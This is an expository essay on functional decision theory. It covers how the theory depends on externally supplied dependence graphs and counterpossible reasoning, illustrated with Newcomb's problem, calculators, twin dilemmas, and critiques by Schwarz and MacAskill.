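# What functional decision theory assumes about dependence in Newcomb, smoking lesion and blackmail cases

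## What must functional decision theory be told before it can give an answer?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she has goals and is uncertain about the world. In most versions, she lists the acts available to her and estimates, for each act, how probable each outcome is if she does it and how good that outcome would be. She then picks the act with the highest probability-weighted average value, called its expected utility. Theorists disagree about how to interpret "if she does it". When the agent imagines doing something, she must decide which parts of the imagined world to change along with it and which to hold fixed.

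Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an act by what it would cause, while evidential decision theory (EDT) rates it by what the agent should expect on learning that she had done it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), in *Functional Decision Theory*. Soares and Levinstein (2017) gave a shorter statement in the conference paper *Cheating Death in Damascus*, and the *Journal of Philosophy* later published a version under the same title (Levinstein and Soares 2020). An agent who follows FDT thinks of herself as carrying out a decision function, a fixed mathematical function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an action. She asks which output of that function would have the best results.

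An agent using functional decision theory (FDT) can't answer without knowing what else would differ if the output of her decision function differed. FDT has an equation for using that information, which has to come from outside the theory.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that started the argument, and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented it in 1969. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds 1,000 dollars. Box B is opaque and holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. A predictor, whose similar predictions have been right 99% of the time, claims to have put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. She has already made her prediction and left. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Her winnings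 in dollars are:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

A CDT agent reasons that she can't now change what is in box B, and that whatever it contains, taking both boxes gets her 1,000 dollars more, so she takes both. An EDT agent takes one box because, given the predictor's record, doing so would be very good evidence that the million is there. An FDT agent also takes one box, but without treating her act as evidence. She reasons that the prediction would be different if her decision function had a different output, because the predictor worked from an accurate representation of how she decides.

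This is the standard example of a Newcomb-like problem, where the outcome correlates with the agent's act although the act doesn't cause it. The three theories can disagree about such problems, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that all three give the same advice whenever the agent's act itself causes every correlation between that act and the rest of the world. Most ordinary choices roughly meet this condition, which is why the examples in this literature are so odd.

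### A graph and an intervention

CDT and FDT both use causal graphs, a tool from statistics and computer science. Each node represents a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first has a direct causal influence on the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, causal modelling began with the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave it the form that decision theorists now use.

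The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the coin lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads again, though the first toss has no influence on the second. Suppose a drawer holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other landing tails 90% of the time. A woman takes a coin at random, tosses it twice and writes down the first result. The graph has four nodes (the bias, the first toss, the second toss and the note) and three arrows, two from the bias to the tosses and one from the first toss to the note.

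If she tosses the coin and sees heads, the chance of heads on the second toss rises from 50% to 82%, because she probably has a heads-biased coin. If she instead lays the coin on the table heads up without tossing it, her note will still read "heads", but she has learned nothing about the coin, so the chance of heads on the next toss stays at 50%. Laying the coin down is an intervention, which sets one variable by hand, so that only its effects need updating. Pearl writes this with the *do* operator, here as do(first toss = heads).

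Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, an Oxford thesis, describes the operation in steps. Fix the value of the chosen node, work forward through its descendants one after another, and let everything that isn't a descendant keep its prior probabilities. The thesis also gives the rule in symbols. Write *X* for the variable that the agent sets, *y* for the values of its descendants and *z* for the values of everything else. Then

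$$P(x, y, z \mid \mathrm{do}(X = x)) = \frac{P(x, y, z)}{P(x \mid z)}$$

and any combination in which *X* has some other value gets probability zero. For the coin, a heads bias together with two heads has an ordinary probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. Dividing by 0.9 gives 0.45. A tails bias together with two heads has probability 0.005, and dividing by 0.1 gives 0.05. The two add up to 0.5, the 50% that common sense expected.

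The same thing can be done with equations instead of arrows. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) gives every variable an equation that lists its direct causes. To intervene on a variable, one deletes its equation and substitutes the chosen value for the variable in the other equations. The equation for the second toss doesn't include the first toss, so intervening on the first doesn't change the second.

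That result depends entirely on the arrows. Someone who thought that the first landing dents the coin would add an arrow from the first toss to the second, and the same operation would then affect the second toss too.

### The two equations

Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT like this, numbering it equation (3):

$$\mathrm{CDT}(P, G, x) := \underset{a \in \mathcal{A}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\left(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{ACT} = a),\ \mathrm{OBS} = x\right) \qquad (3)$$

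In words: the agent has a probability distribution *P*, a causal graph *G* and an observation *x*. For each available action *a*, she sets the variable for her physical act to *a* by intervention, takes *x* as observed, and works out the expected value of *V*, the utility of the outcome. She does the action for which that number is highest. (EDT's equation has no *do* and no *G*. An EDT agent simply conditions on having done *a*, as the woman with the coin conditions on having seen heads.)

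FDT is equation (4):

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P, G, x) := \underset{a \in \mathcal{A}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\left(V \mid \mathrm{do}\left(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P}, \underline{G}, \underline{x}) = a\right)\right) \qquad (4)$$

The agent again has probabilities, a graph and an observation. For each action *a*, she supposes that her decision procedure, run on these inputs, outputs *a*, then follows the graph's arrows from that output and calculates the expected value of *V*. She takes the action with the highest expected value.

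FDT occurs on both sides of (4), and the underlining is there to avoid circularity. The underlined expression on the right-hand side names a variable in the agent's model. This variable represents what her procedure will output, and she can include it in her model without knowing its value. Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene to show that a procedure can contain an accurate description of itself in this way.

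The CDT and FDT equations differ in two places. First, a CDT agent intervenes on her act, while an FDT agent intervenes on the output of the function that produces the act. Soares and Levinstein summarize this as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." Second, they treat observations differently. A CDT agent who sees *x* updates her probabilities on *x* and then intervenes on the same node as before. An FDT agent who sees *x* changes which node she intervenes on, and picks the one for the output of her function on input *x*. FDT still recommends acts, such as taking one box, rather than what sort of algorithm to have.

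### What the extra arrows stand for

In CDT the arrows of *G* stand for causation. An FDT agent intervenes on a node for the output of its decision function, and the arrows leading out of that node stand for what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence, because the output isn't a physical event that could cause other events. Something subjunctively depends on a decision function if it would be different had the function's output been different.

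Under Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. They illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working properly and both adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows 7336 too, though she might have misread the number or a cosmic ray might have hit the circuitry. The displays would match even without a common cause in the history of engineering, for example if the calculators were on different sides of the universe and one was built by humans and the other by aliens who had discovered arithmetic for themselves.

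Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. Suppose a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows. What she writes depends causally on the display, and it also depends on it subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the display had been different. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. Suppose her calculator and one in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. If she had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

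These examples convey the idea but don't provide a test for new cases. Barnett observes that Yudkowsky and Soares give no strict definition covering every instance, and offers a reconstruction with three sufficient conditions. *B* subjunctively depends on *A* if any of these holds: both are physical events and *A* causes *B*; *A* gives the output of the agent's decision function on some input and *B* follows logically from *A*; or *A* gives that output and *B* describes what the agent physically does. The last condition covers only the agent's own body. When Barnett applies the theory to an agent and her psychological twin, the arrow to the twin's behaviour comes from Yudkowsky and Soares's original remark about two systems computing the same function, so whoever applies the theory must still specify that the twin is such a system.

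The node represents the output of a function, and logic fixes that output for any given input. If the agent's decision function returns one-boxing on her beliefs and observations, there is no possible world where it returns two-boxing on the same ones, just as there is none where 6288 + 1048 equals anything but 7336. So when she considers what would follow from the option she won't choose, she is supposing something impossible. A conditional whose "if" clause could not have been true is called a counterpossible, and FDT agents can't avoid them.

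The usual theories of conditionals don't help much here. In Robert Stalnaker's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a conditional is true if its "then" part holds in the nearest possible world where its "if" part holds, or if there is no such world. No possible world has 6288 + 1048 equal to 7000, so the theory makes it true that if the sum were 7000, the Tokyo calculator would show 7000. For the same reason, it makes it true that the calculator would turn green. FDT needs a theory that makes the first conditional true but not the second.

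### The graph is an input

Yudkowsky and Soares first tried to write FDT with an operator that would take any sentence of logic or mathematics and return the probabilities appropriate to supposing it true. They had no definition for such an operator, so they used a graph instead. CDT already requires someone to supply the causal structure of the problem along with the probabilities, and they reasoned that FDT can require the logical and mathematical structure as well. The *G* in equation (4) is therefore a dependence graph, whose arrows show what changes when the output of the decision function changes. Like CDT's causal graph, it must be supplied from outside the theory, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how to construct one.

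In the calculator example, the graph has a node for the sum 6288 + 1048, with arrows to the displays in Paris and Tokyo, and another arrow from the Paris display to the scribe's note. Each calculator's colour has its own node, which isn't connected to the sum. If the sum is set to 7000, both displays change to 7000, the note changes with them, and the colours stay pink. A short program could work out these changes from the graph, but drawing the graph took knowledge. Someone had to judge that both machines work, that both are doing this sum, and that their colours are unrelated to it.

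Some arrows are harder to decide on than these. For example, if 6288 + 1048 were 7000, it is unclear whether 6288 + 1049 would be 7001 or still 7337. Equation (4) can be applied equally well with or without an arrow from the first sum to the second, so it doesn't determine whether the graph should include one.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that they use graphs only for the independence relations the graphs encode. They say that a CDT agent, for example, will make the same choice under any other formalism that respects those relations. Someone who prefers equations, or sentences like "if my function returned this, that would happen", still has to make the same decisions in that notation.

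### Rule, graph and story

A verdict in FDT involves a decision rule, a graph and a story. The rule is equation (4), which is the same for every problem. It operates only on the graph, which differs from problem to problem, and the probabilities. The story is the English description of the boxes, predictors or letters, which equation (4) cannot take as input.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that their *P*s and *G*s describe an agent's model of her situation. When she changes a variable, she changes only the model, not the situation. Soares and Levinstein likewise describe the graph as encoding the agent's "views on subjunctive dependence", which can be wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares set that possibility aside by considering only agents whose models are accurate. This is reasonable when comparing decision rules, but whoever writes down the model then has to know what an accurate one would look like.

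Sjölander complains that decision theorists tend to treat causal diagrams as heuristic devices rather than formal objects, and that they rarely distinguish what an agent believes about a problem from how the problem really is. Sjölander proposes giving the agent's subjective model its own variable. The agent then chooses according to her model, and the actual structure of the situation determines what she gets.

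Earlier decision theories also required turning a story into something one can calculate with, and this was never automatic. The table for Newcomb's problem above has a column for each prediction, but the same story can be described just as accurately with columns for whether the predictor was right or wrong. Taking one box then pays 1,000,000 dollars if she was right and nothing if she was wrong, while taking both pays 1,000 if she was right and 1,001,000 if she was wrong. Neither row is better in both columns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the dominance argument for two-boxing, which needs one row to be better whatever the state of the world, therefore doesn't apply to this version of the table.

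The corresponding step in FDT is a dependence judgement, in which the modeller decides whether to draw an arrow from the decision function to some feature of the problem. Two people who read the same story and accept the same equation can give the agent opposite advice because they disagree about a single arrow.

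## What do the theory's authors say they have left undefined?

Equation (4) can't settle a disagreement about an arrow, and the people who developed FDT have admitted since 2009 that they have no general method for settling one. They first admitted this about timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. Under TDT, as under FDT, an agent should choose as though she controlled the output of her computation everywhere it is carried out.

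### Calculators on Mars and Venus

Yudkowsky argued for adding such computations to causal graphs in two 2009 posts on the discussion site LessWrong, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* and *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. Suppose a factory on Earth makes two calculators, sets both to multiply 123 by 456, and ships one to Mars and the other to Venus. An observer inspects every part of both machines before they leave but doesn't do the multiplication. By the standard rules for causal graphs, if neither of two events causes the other, and she knows the state of all their common causes and has seen none of their common effects, she should learn nothing new about one event from learning about the other.

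Sealed envelopes follow this rule. If she read a letter before someone put copies of it into two envelopes, she learns nothing new about the one on Venus by opening the one on Mars. The calculators seem to violate it. If she saw 56,088 on the Mars display, she would become confident that the Venus display also shows 56,088, even though she already knew the full initial physical state of both machines. Yudkowsky concluded that the graph needs another node for the unknown result of 123 × 456, with an arrow to each display.

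In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* he also answered the objection that he was just postulating the answer he wanted in Newcomb's problem, by declaring that the predictor's copy of a computation changes whenever the agent's does. He replied that the rules of causal graphs require this. Suppose the agent knows her own source code and the predictor's, but not yet her decision. Neither her act nor the prediction causes the other. If her uncertainties about the two are still correlated, they must have a common cause that she hasn't observed, and he took this to be the output of her own computation. He invited readers to produce a different graph that fitted the same facts.

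This is a good argument for having the node, but it gives little guidance about where to draw arrows in other cases. It starts from a correlation stipulated in the story, and in its clearest example two machines do the same sum. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* Yudkowsky admitted "visible incompletenesses" in how to generate graphs for harder cases. These included computations that depend on other computations, that correlate with them only uncertainly, or that reason about them abstractly without simulating them exactly. The last kind would include a predictor who works out what an agent will do by thinking about her, without running a copy of her.

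He didn't think CDT was better off, because its defenders treated their counterfactuals as "mana from heaven". He also wrote that understanding the causal structure of the world is in general "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a machine with human-level intelligence. In philosophical dilemmas, he said, the story gives the structure implicitly, and he was relying on human readers to extract it.

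In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Yudkowsky described TDT as an extension of causal decision networks that represents uncertainty about correlated computations, including the agent's own decision process. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *timeless decision theory* likewise describes the new nodes as abstract computations together with the agent's uncertainty about their results, so a computation gets a node because its result is uncertain. In 2015 Soares and Fallenstein tried to formalize a theory of this kind, once with graphical models and once with proof search, but in 2017 Soares still counted the problem as open.

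### The missing operator

Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. To avoid the problem, they considered a variant named FDT′, in which an agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. She goes through a list of functions and copies whichever would do best. It is at least possible for her to use another function, so this looks easier to imagine than a function giving an output it doesn't give.

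Having the agent search a list of functions doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has modelled the function that does the searching. For the prediction to match the act, the agent must imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function predicts as if it behaved like the function on the list. This again requires her to suppose that her actual function has a different output.

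Yudkowsky and Soares say that when an agent imagines two different actions, FDT requires her to imagine corresponding changes in everything that depends on her decision function's output, and in nothing else. They set aside how she performs this "feat of imagination". Their condition describes a correct hypothetical, but the agent can check that she has met it only if she already knows what depends on that output.

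The operator that they wanted for supposing sentences true, and replaced with a graph for want of a definition, is called *true*. Their example of its use involves two unproved conjectures. The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, and the Riemann hypothesis concerns a function closely tied to how the primes are distributed. With the operator, an agent could work out how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. She could also apply it to her own decision function:

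$$\mathrm{FDT}^*(P,x) = \underset{a \in \mathcal{A}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\left(V \mid \mathtt{true}\left(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{x}) = a\right)\right)$$

This formula does not include the graph *G*. An agent with a working *true* operator could use just her probabilities and observations to calculate what else changes when her function returns *a*. For equation (4), whoever draws the graph has to work out by hand what the operator was supposed to calculate.

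In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares mention another hope among functional decision theorists, to condition on logical facts as one conditions on ordinary evidence. This would give an evidential version of FDT, also without a graph. The obstacle is that conditioning on a sentence requires dividing by its probability. If the agent knows all of logic and mathematics, a false sentence about her function's output has probability zero, so the division is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has a formal definition of conditional probability that works for false logical sentences.

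The theory's authors concede that equation (4) rests on "shakier philosophical foundations" than the equation for CDT. Pearl has explained how to deduce causal structure from observation and experiment, but no one has done the same for the other kinds of subjunctive dependence. That is harder because no experiment can vary a mathematical fact. Someone who suspects that tossing a coin dents it can toss many coins and compare them with coins left on the table, but she can't make 6288 + 1048 equal 7000 to see how calculators would respond.

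Yudkowsky and Soares say that discovering dependence structure is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and they doubt whether Pearl's framework can accommodate a solution. They also lack a formal criterion for fair problems and a formal account of what makes a decision theory optimal. They take no position on what sort of thing a computation is.

### Cases said to be clear

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein say that FDT needs a theory of similarity between algorithms and a theory of counterpossibles. If a predictor runs a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent, the two aren't computing the same function, yet FDT is supposed to treat their outputs as varying together. Soares and Levinstein say that neither theory exists in full, and that FDT will stay "underspecified in important respects" until both do, unless someone reformulates it to avoid needing them.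 They leave this work for another occasion because they think the dependences are clear in all the cases they discuss. They expect the right theory to make the outputs of all instances of the same function vary together.

They do allow for an agent who isn't sure which graph is right. She gives each candidate graph *G*ᵢ a probability, calculates the expected utility of an act under each, and averages:

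$$U(a) = \sum_i \sum_{s} P(G_i)\, P\left(s \mid \mathrm{do}_i(\mathrm{FDT}(P,G) = a)\right)\, u(o[a,s])$$

Here *s* ranges over states of the world, and *u*(*o*[*a*, *s*]) is the utility of doing *a* in state *s*. In Newcomb's problem this means the agent's doubts matter little. If the prediction depends on her output, one-boxing is worth 990,000 dollars and two-boxing 11,000, a difference of 979,000. If it doesn't, two-boxing is better by 1,000. One-boxing comes out ahead if she gives the arrow from her output to the prediction a probability above roughly 0.1%. If the stakes were less lopsided, the weights would matter more. In either case someone still has to say which graphs are candidates and how probable each is, which requires some idea of what would count as evidence for an arrow.

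Soares and Levinstein suggest that an agent can partly infer the dependences from her conditional probabilities. She can't infer them fully, because different dependences can produce the same probabilities. In the example of the two kinds of coin, the chance of a second head after a first would be 82% whether a shared bias produced the correlation or the first toss somehow influenced the second.

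Their claim that the cases are clear doesn't fit all of their own cases. In Psychopath Button, which they take from the philosopher Andy Egan, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without them, but she is quite confident that only a psychopath would press it, and she would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Soares and Levinstein say there are various ways to model this for FDT. They choose to treat being a psychopath as a matter of how one would act in various circumstances, which makes it depend on the output of the agent's function. She therefore doesn't press the button, because she reasons that if she did, she would be a psychopath.

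Soares and Levinstein also mention a reading on which the agent's psychopathy affects her conduct without going through her reasoning, so the arrow from her output to her psychopathy disappears. The story fits both readings, so the dependences were unclear until they chose one.

Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the institute behind the 2017 FDT paper, commented below the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He wrote that, as he understood it, FDT was "an umbrella term for MIRI-style decision theories" and was vague "partly by design", so that it could illustrate the main points without too many commitments.

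Demski recommended updateless decision theory (UDT) as the more concrete example. UDT picks the policy with the highest expected utility under the agent's prior, before any observation. He said this makes perfect sense for a single player in a game written out as a tree of moves, but doesn't deal with several players or uncertainty about logic. He also said the FDT paper focused on cases where uncertainty about logic makes expected utility under the prior unclear, because those are the hardest.

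If Demski is right, it's a mistake to criticize FDT for not being a finished algorithm. But then "FDT recommends one-boxing" can only mean that the theories FDT covers recommend it when given a suitable account of dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares say something similar in their conclusion, where they promise a step-by-step procedure to anyone who already has a probabilistic model and a theory of subjunctive dependence.

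### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, later published *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he worries that they say little about how an agent should revise her probabilities when she supposes that FDT has a certain output. He knows of no good model for supposing something impossible.

Mathematicians suppose impossible things when they argue by *reductio ad absurdum*. To prove that there is no largest prime, for example, they suppose that there is one and derive a prime that isn't among all the primes. Schwarz observes that in such arguments they accept "if A were so, B would be so" whenever they can derive B from A, even if B is a contradiction. But anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT's conditionals worked this way, the false supposition that FDT recommends two-boxing would imply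 both that box B is empty and that it contains a million dollars. An agent could derive any payoff for the option she won't choose, so comparing her options would be pointless.

MacAskill reaches a similar result by trying to imagine the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 = 7336 is false. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so if this sum is false, either mathematics is radically different there or every mathematical proposition is true. In either case, he imagines a world without atoms or electrons, and so without anything of value. He concludes that without an account of these conditionals, FDT is more a "promissory note" than a new decision theory.

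Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this by comparing hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, which can leave out a great deal, rather than treating them as possible worlds that exist independently of the agent. On a graph, setting the sum to 7000 changes only the two displays and the scribe's note, because no arrow leads from the sum to the laws of physics. The graph prevents the explosion, but only because whoever drew it left those arrows out. They can't justify the omission by saying that nothing else follows from the false sum, because in ordinary logic everything does.

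Schwarz also doubts that the revised probabilities would still obey the probability calculus. The agent presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic while she supposes that her function has an output that arithmetic rules out. She is then certain of some premises and also certain that something they entail is false, which violates the calculus.

This is hard to see in the small graphs used in the literature. A graph for Newcomb's problem might have nodes for the agent's output, her act, the prediction and the contents of box B. If she sets the output to two-boxing, her probabilities for these variables are still coherent. But she also knows arithmetic and her own source code, which together entail one-boxing, so she must give up some of this knowledge to stay coherent. If she gives up her belief about her code, she is supposing that she runs a different function, as in FDT′. If she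 gives up some arithmetic, she has to decide which part, and which other beliefs to give up with it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce covers FDT. The theorem shows that agents whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Schwarz points out that it assumes an agent's probabilities stay coherent when the agent supposes something. Even a little incoherence conflicts with that assumption, though it might not bother someone who treats hypotheticals only as a rough aid to calculation.

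Schwarz's remaining worry would arise even if the supposition were possible. Supposing that a particular woman takes one box on Tuesday changes a single event, but supposing that FDT has a certain output for a certain problem is general, with no time or place. FDT might in fact return B for one problem and B′ for another. The worry is whether an agent who supposes that it returns A for the first problem may still assume that it returns B′ for the second. If she may not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

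Yudkowsky and Soares give an example that needs a link of this kind. An agent values getting fit at $1,000,000, which takes a few dozen trips to the gym, and values skipping each trip at $1,000. They say an FDT agent goes today, because if today's decision doesn't differ in any relevant way from next week's, she should assume she'll do the same then. But she will have different observations next week, so equation (4) has separate nodes for her output today and her output next week, and nothing in the equation connects them. Someone has to decide that the two situations are similar enough for an arrow, and Soares and Levinstein's missing theory of similarity would justify that decision.

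Schwarz wonders why the agent should suppose anything impossible. She could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem, which might easily have been true. The twin prisoner's dilemma is one likely reason not to. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. FDT recommends cooperation because both compute the same function. But if the agent supposes only that she herself is a different kind of person, it remains open whether her twin would be different too. If the twin would stay the same, defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Schwarz's proposal avoids the impossible supposition, but someone would still have to specify what else changes along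 with the agent.

### Unproved conjectures and known falsehoods

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They argue that the task can't be impossible, since mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", even though either that claim or its negation is probably a contradiction.

Being unsure whether a claim is true is different from supposing a claim that one knows to be false. A mathematician who is unsure about the twin prime conjecture can give it a probability and ask what else would hold if it failed, without contradicting anything she knows. But she knows that 6288 + 1048 is not 7000. If someone asks her what would be different if it were, her experience with open conjectures doesn't tell her which of the other things she knows to keep.

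An FDT agent who is still deliberating may seem to be in the mathematician's position, since she hasn't worked out what her function returns, just as the observer hasn't multiplied 123 by 456. This is the best case for Yudkowsky and Soares's reply, and it fits Yudkowsky's 2009 argument for logical nodes. But *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* shows with an example that not knowing her output isn't enough. An agent can choose among numbered actions, each worth its own number. After working out that action 7 is worth 7, she considers action 6 and reasons, "If I choose this one, it must be worth at least 7, because I always choose the best." The inference is sound given what she knows about herself, but it misleads her about action 6, which is worth only 6.

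Yudkowsky's remedy was to intervene on the output, so that the agent draws conclusions about what depends on it but not about what led to it. A mathematician exploring a conjecture can follow all of its implications, but the agent has to ignore some and needs the graph to determine which.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that an FDT agent facing Newcomb's problem should be almost certain that she will one-box, since she can follow the argument for doing so. They ask whether she would then take both boxes, since she is 99% sure that the million is there. They answer that she must imagine her function having a different output, much as we should expect elliptic curves to have different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false. But mathematicians proved that theorem in the 1990s, so the comparison involves supposing something we know is false. The twin prime conjecture doesn't show how to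 do that, because nobody knows whether it is true.

The agent's small remaining doubt about her output doesn't solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares show why in their criticism of EDT, using the Cosmic Ray Problem. An agent may take either $1 or $100, but a cosmic ray has a tiny chance of reversing her choice, in which case she'll need a check-up costing $1,000. If an EDT agent is nearly sure that she takes the $1, she regards taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit her, so she takes the $1. An FDT agent who merely conditioned on an output she thought almost impossible might likewise conclude that something strange had happened to her, and evaluate the option as if it had.

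Yudkowsky and Soares are more convincing when they say that FDT agents don't need to evaluate every counterpossible, only to answer questions such as how a predictor's prediction would change if their own output were different. People have some ability to notice when others are predicting them and to think about what follows, which may be why the arrow in Newcomb's problem strikes so many readers as obvious. This ability shows that people have workable heuristics, but not what those heuristics are, or whose are right when two people disagree. Someone has to say what would make an answer correct before anyone can write a program to work out whether 6288 + 1049 would change along with 6288 + 1048.

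## Which facts about the predictor make the agent take one box?

In Newcomb's problem, 99% of the predictor's similar predictions have been right, but the problem doesn't specify how she makes them. An FDT agent needs to know, because the agent's graph must show whether the prediction would change with the agent's output. Yudkowsky and Soares supply the missing fact: "We can assume that the predictor builds a representation of the agent". They also assume that she bases her prediction on this representation, which might be a mental model, a set of notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation.

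With that assumption they can draw the graph. The node for the output of the agent's decision function has one arrow to her act and another to the prediction. The second arrow is the dependence judgement in Newcomb's problem. A separate node, for whether the predictor is right, also points to the prediction. The prediction determines what is in box B, and the act and the box together determine the winnings. A CDT agent intervenes on the act rather than the output, and no arrow leads from the act to the prediction.

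### From computing a function to representing it

The definition of subjunctive dependence covers two systems that compute the same function. It fits the psychological twins, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that the predictor "is not literally implementing the same decision function as the agent". They say she has an accurate mental representation of the agent's function, so in effect the agent has a twin inside the predictor's mind.

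How far the definition has to be stretched depends on how the predictor represents the agent. A faithful simulation runs the function, so the definition applies directly. Notes on scratch paper don't compute anything, but if the predictor works through them line by line to find out what the agent would do, her own reasoning computes the function, only more slowly. If the notes just read "always picks the cautious option" and she predicts from that, she could be right 99% of the time even though only the agent has computed the function.

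Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a predictor who is good at reasoning about FDT. She can follow the argument for one-boxing, so she can easily predict that an FDT agent will one-box. She needs to know which theory the agent follows but doesn't need a copy of the agent, just as a mathematician can prove what a program will return without running it. It is reasonable to think that her prediction would have been different if the function had returned something else. But that claim goes beyond the definition, and justifying it would require the theory of algorithmic similarity that Soares and Levinstein say FDT needs.

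Imperfect predictors raise the same difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such a predictor to a calculator hit by a cosmic ray, but that calculator was designed to do the right sum. A predictor with a crude model of the agent may compute a different function from the start and still usually get the right answer.

### What the arrow is worth

With the arrow in place, the agent supposes that her function returns one-boxing, and the chance of a full box becomes 99%. One-boxing is then worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars. If she supposes that it returns two-boxing, the chance falls to 1%, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 dollars. (An EDT agent gets the same figures by conditioning on her act, though Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the first one as 999,000.)

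Without the arrow, box B has some chance *p* of being full, and *p* stays the same whatever the agent supposes. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000*p* dollars and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000 dollars, the same values a CDT agent calculates. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more however accurate the predictor is.

With the arrow, the agent still takes one box when the predictor is much less accurate. At 60% accuracy, one-boxing is worth 0.6 × 1,000,000 = 600,000 dollars and two-boxing is worth 0.4 × 1,001,000 + 0.6 × 1,000 = 401,000 dollars.

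| | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow, 99% accuracy | 990,000 | 11,000 | One-boxing, by 979,000 |
| Arrow, 60% accuracy | 600,000 | 401,000 | One-boxing, by 199,000 |
| No arrow, any accuracy | 1,000,000*p* | 1,000,000*p* + 1,000 | Two-boxing, by 1,000 |

For the general condition, let *p*₁ be the chance of a full box if the function returns one-boxing, and *p*₂ the chance if it returns two-boxing. One-boxing is better when

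$$1{,}000{,}000\,p_1 > 1{,}000{,}000\,p_2 + 1{,}000, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p_1 - p_2 > 0.001$$

So the agent should one-box if her output shifts the chance of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the predictor has the same accuracy *q* with one-boxers and two-boxers, the shift is 2*q* − 1, and any accuracy above 50.05% is enough. Her choice therefore depends almost entirely on whether she has drawn the arrow, since the predictor's accuracy only has to pass this low threshold if she has and is irrelevant if she hasn't.

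The threshold is this low because it equals the money in box A divided by the money that box B might hold. If box B could hold only 10,000 dollars, the output would have to shift the chance that box B is full by more than 10 percentage points, and the predictor would need to be right more than 55% of the time.

Defenders of CDT argue that two-boxing is better whatever box B contains. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this requires imagining a different act while holding fixed the behavior of the agent's decision function, and compare it to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. They also point out that every way of constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of one act dominating another, so appealing to dominance can't show which way is correct. For the same reason, it can't show whether the arrow belongs in the graph.

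### Predictors who don't model the agent

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that a predictor can succeed without running or representing the agent's algorithm. She might know only the agent's nationality, if Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. She might know how the agent has acted before. Or she might have painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour and the agent will struggle not to pick it up.

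MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting a person are like these. On the interpretation he finds most natural, FDT treats the correlation in such cases as merely statistical, so it recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate the theory. FDT's defenders can't dismiss these predictors as too crude to matter, because a predictor barely better than chance is enough to create a Newcomb problem.

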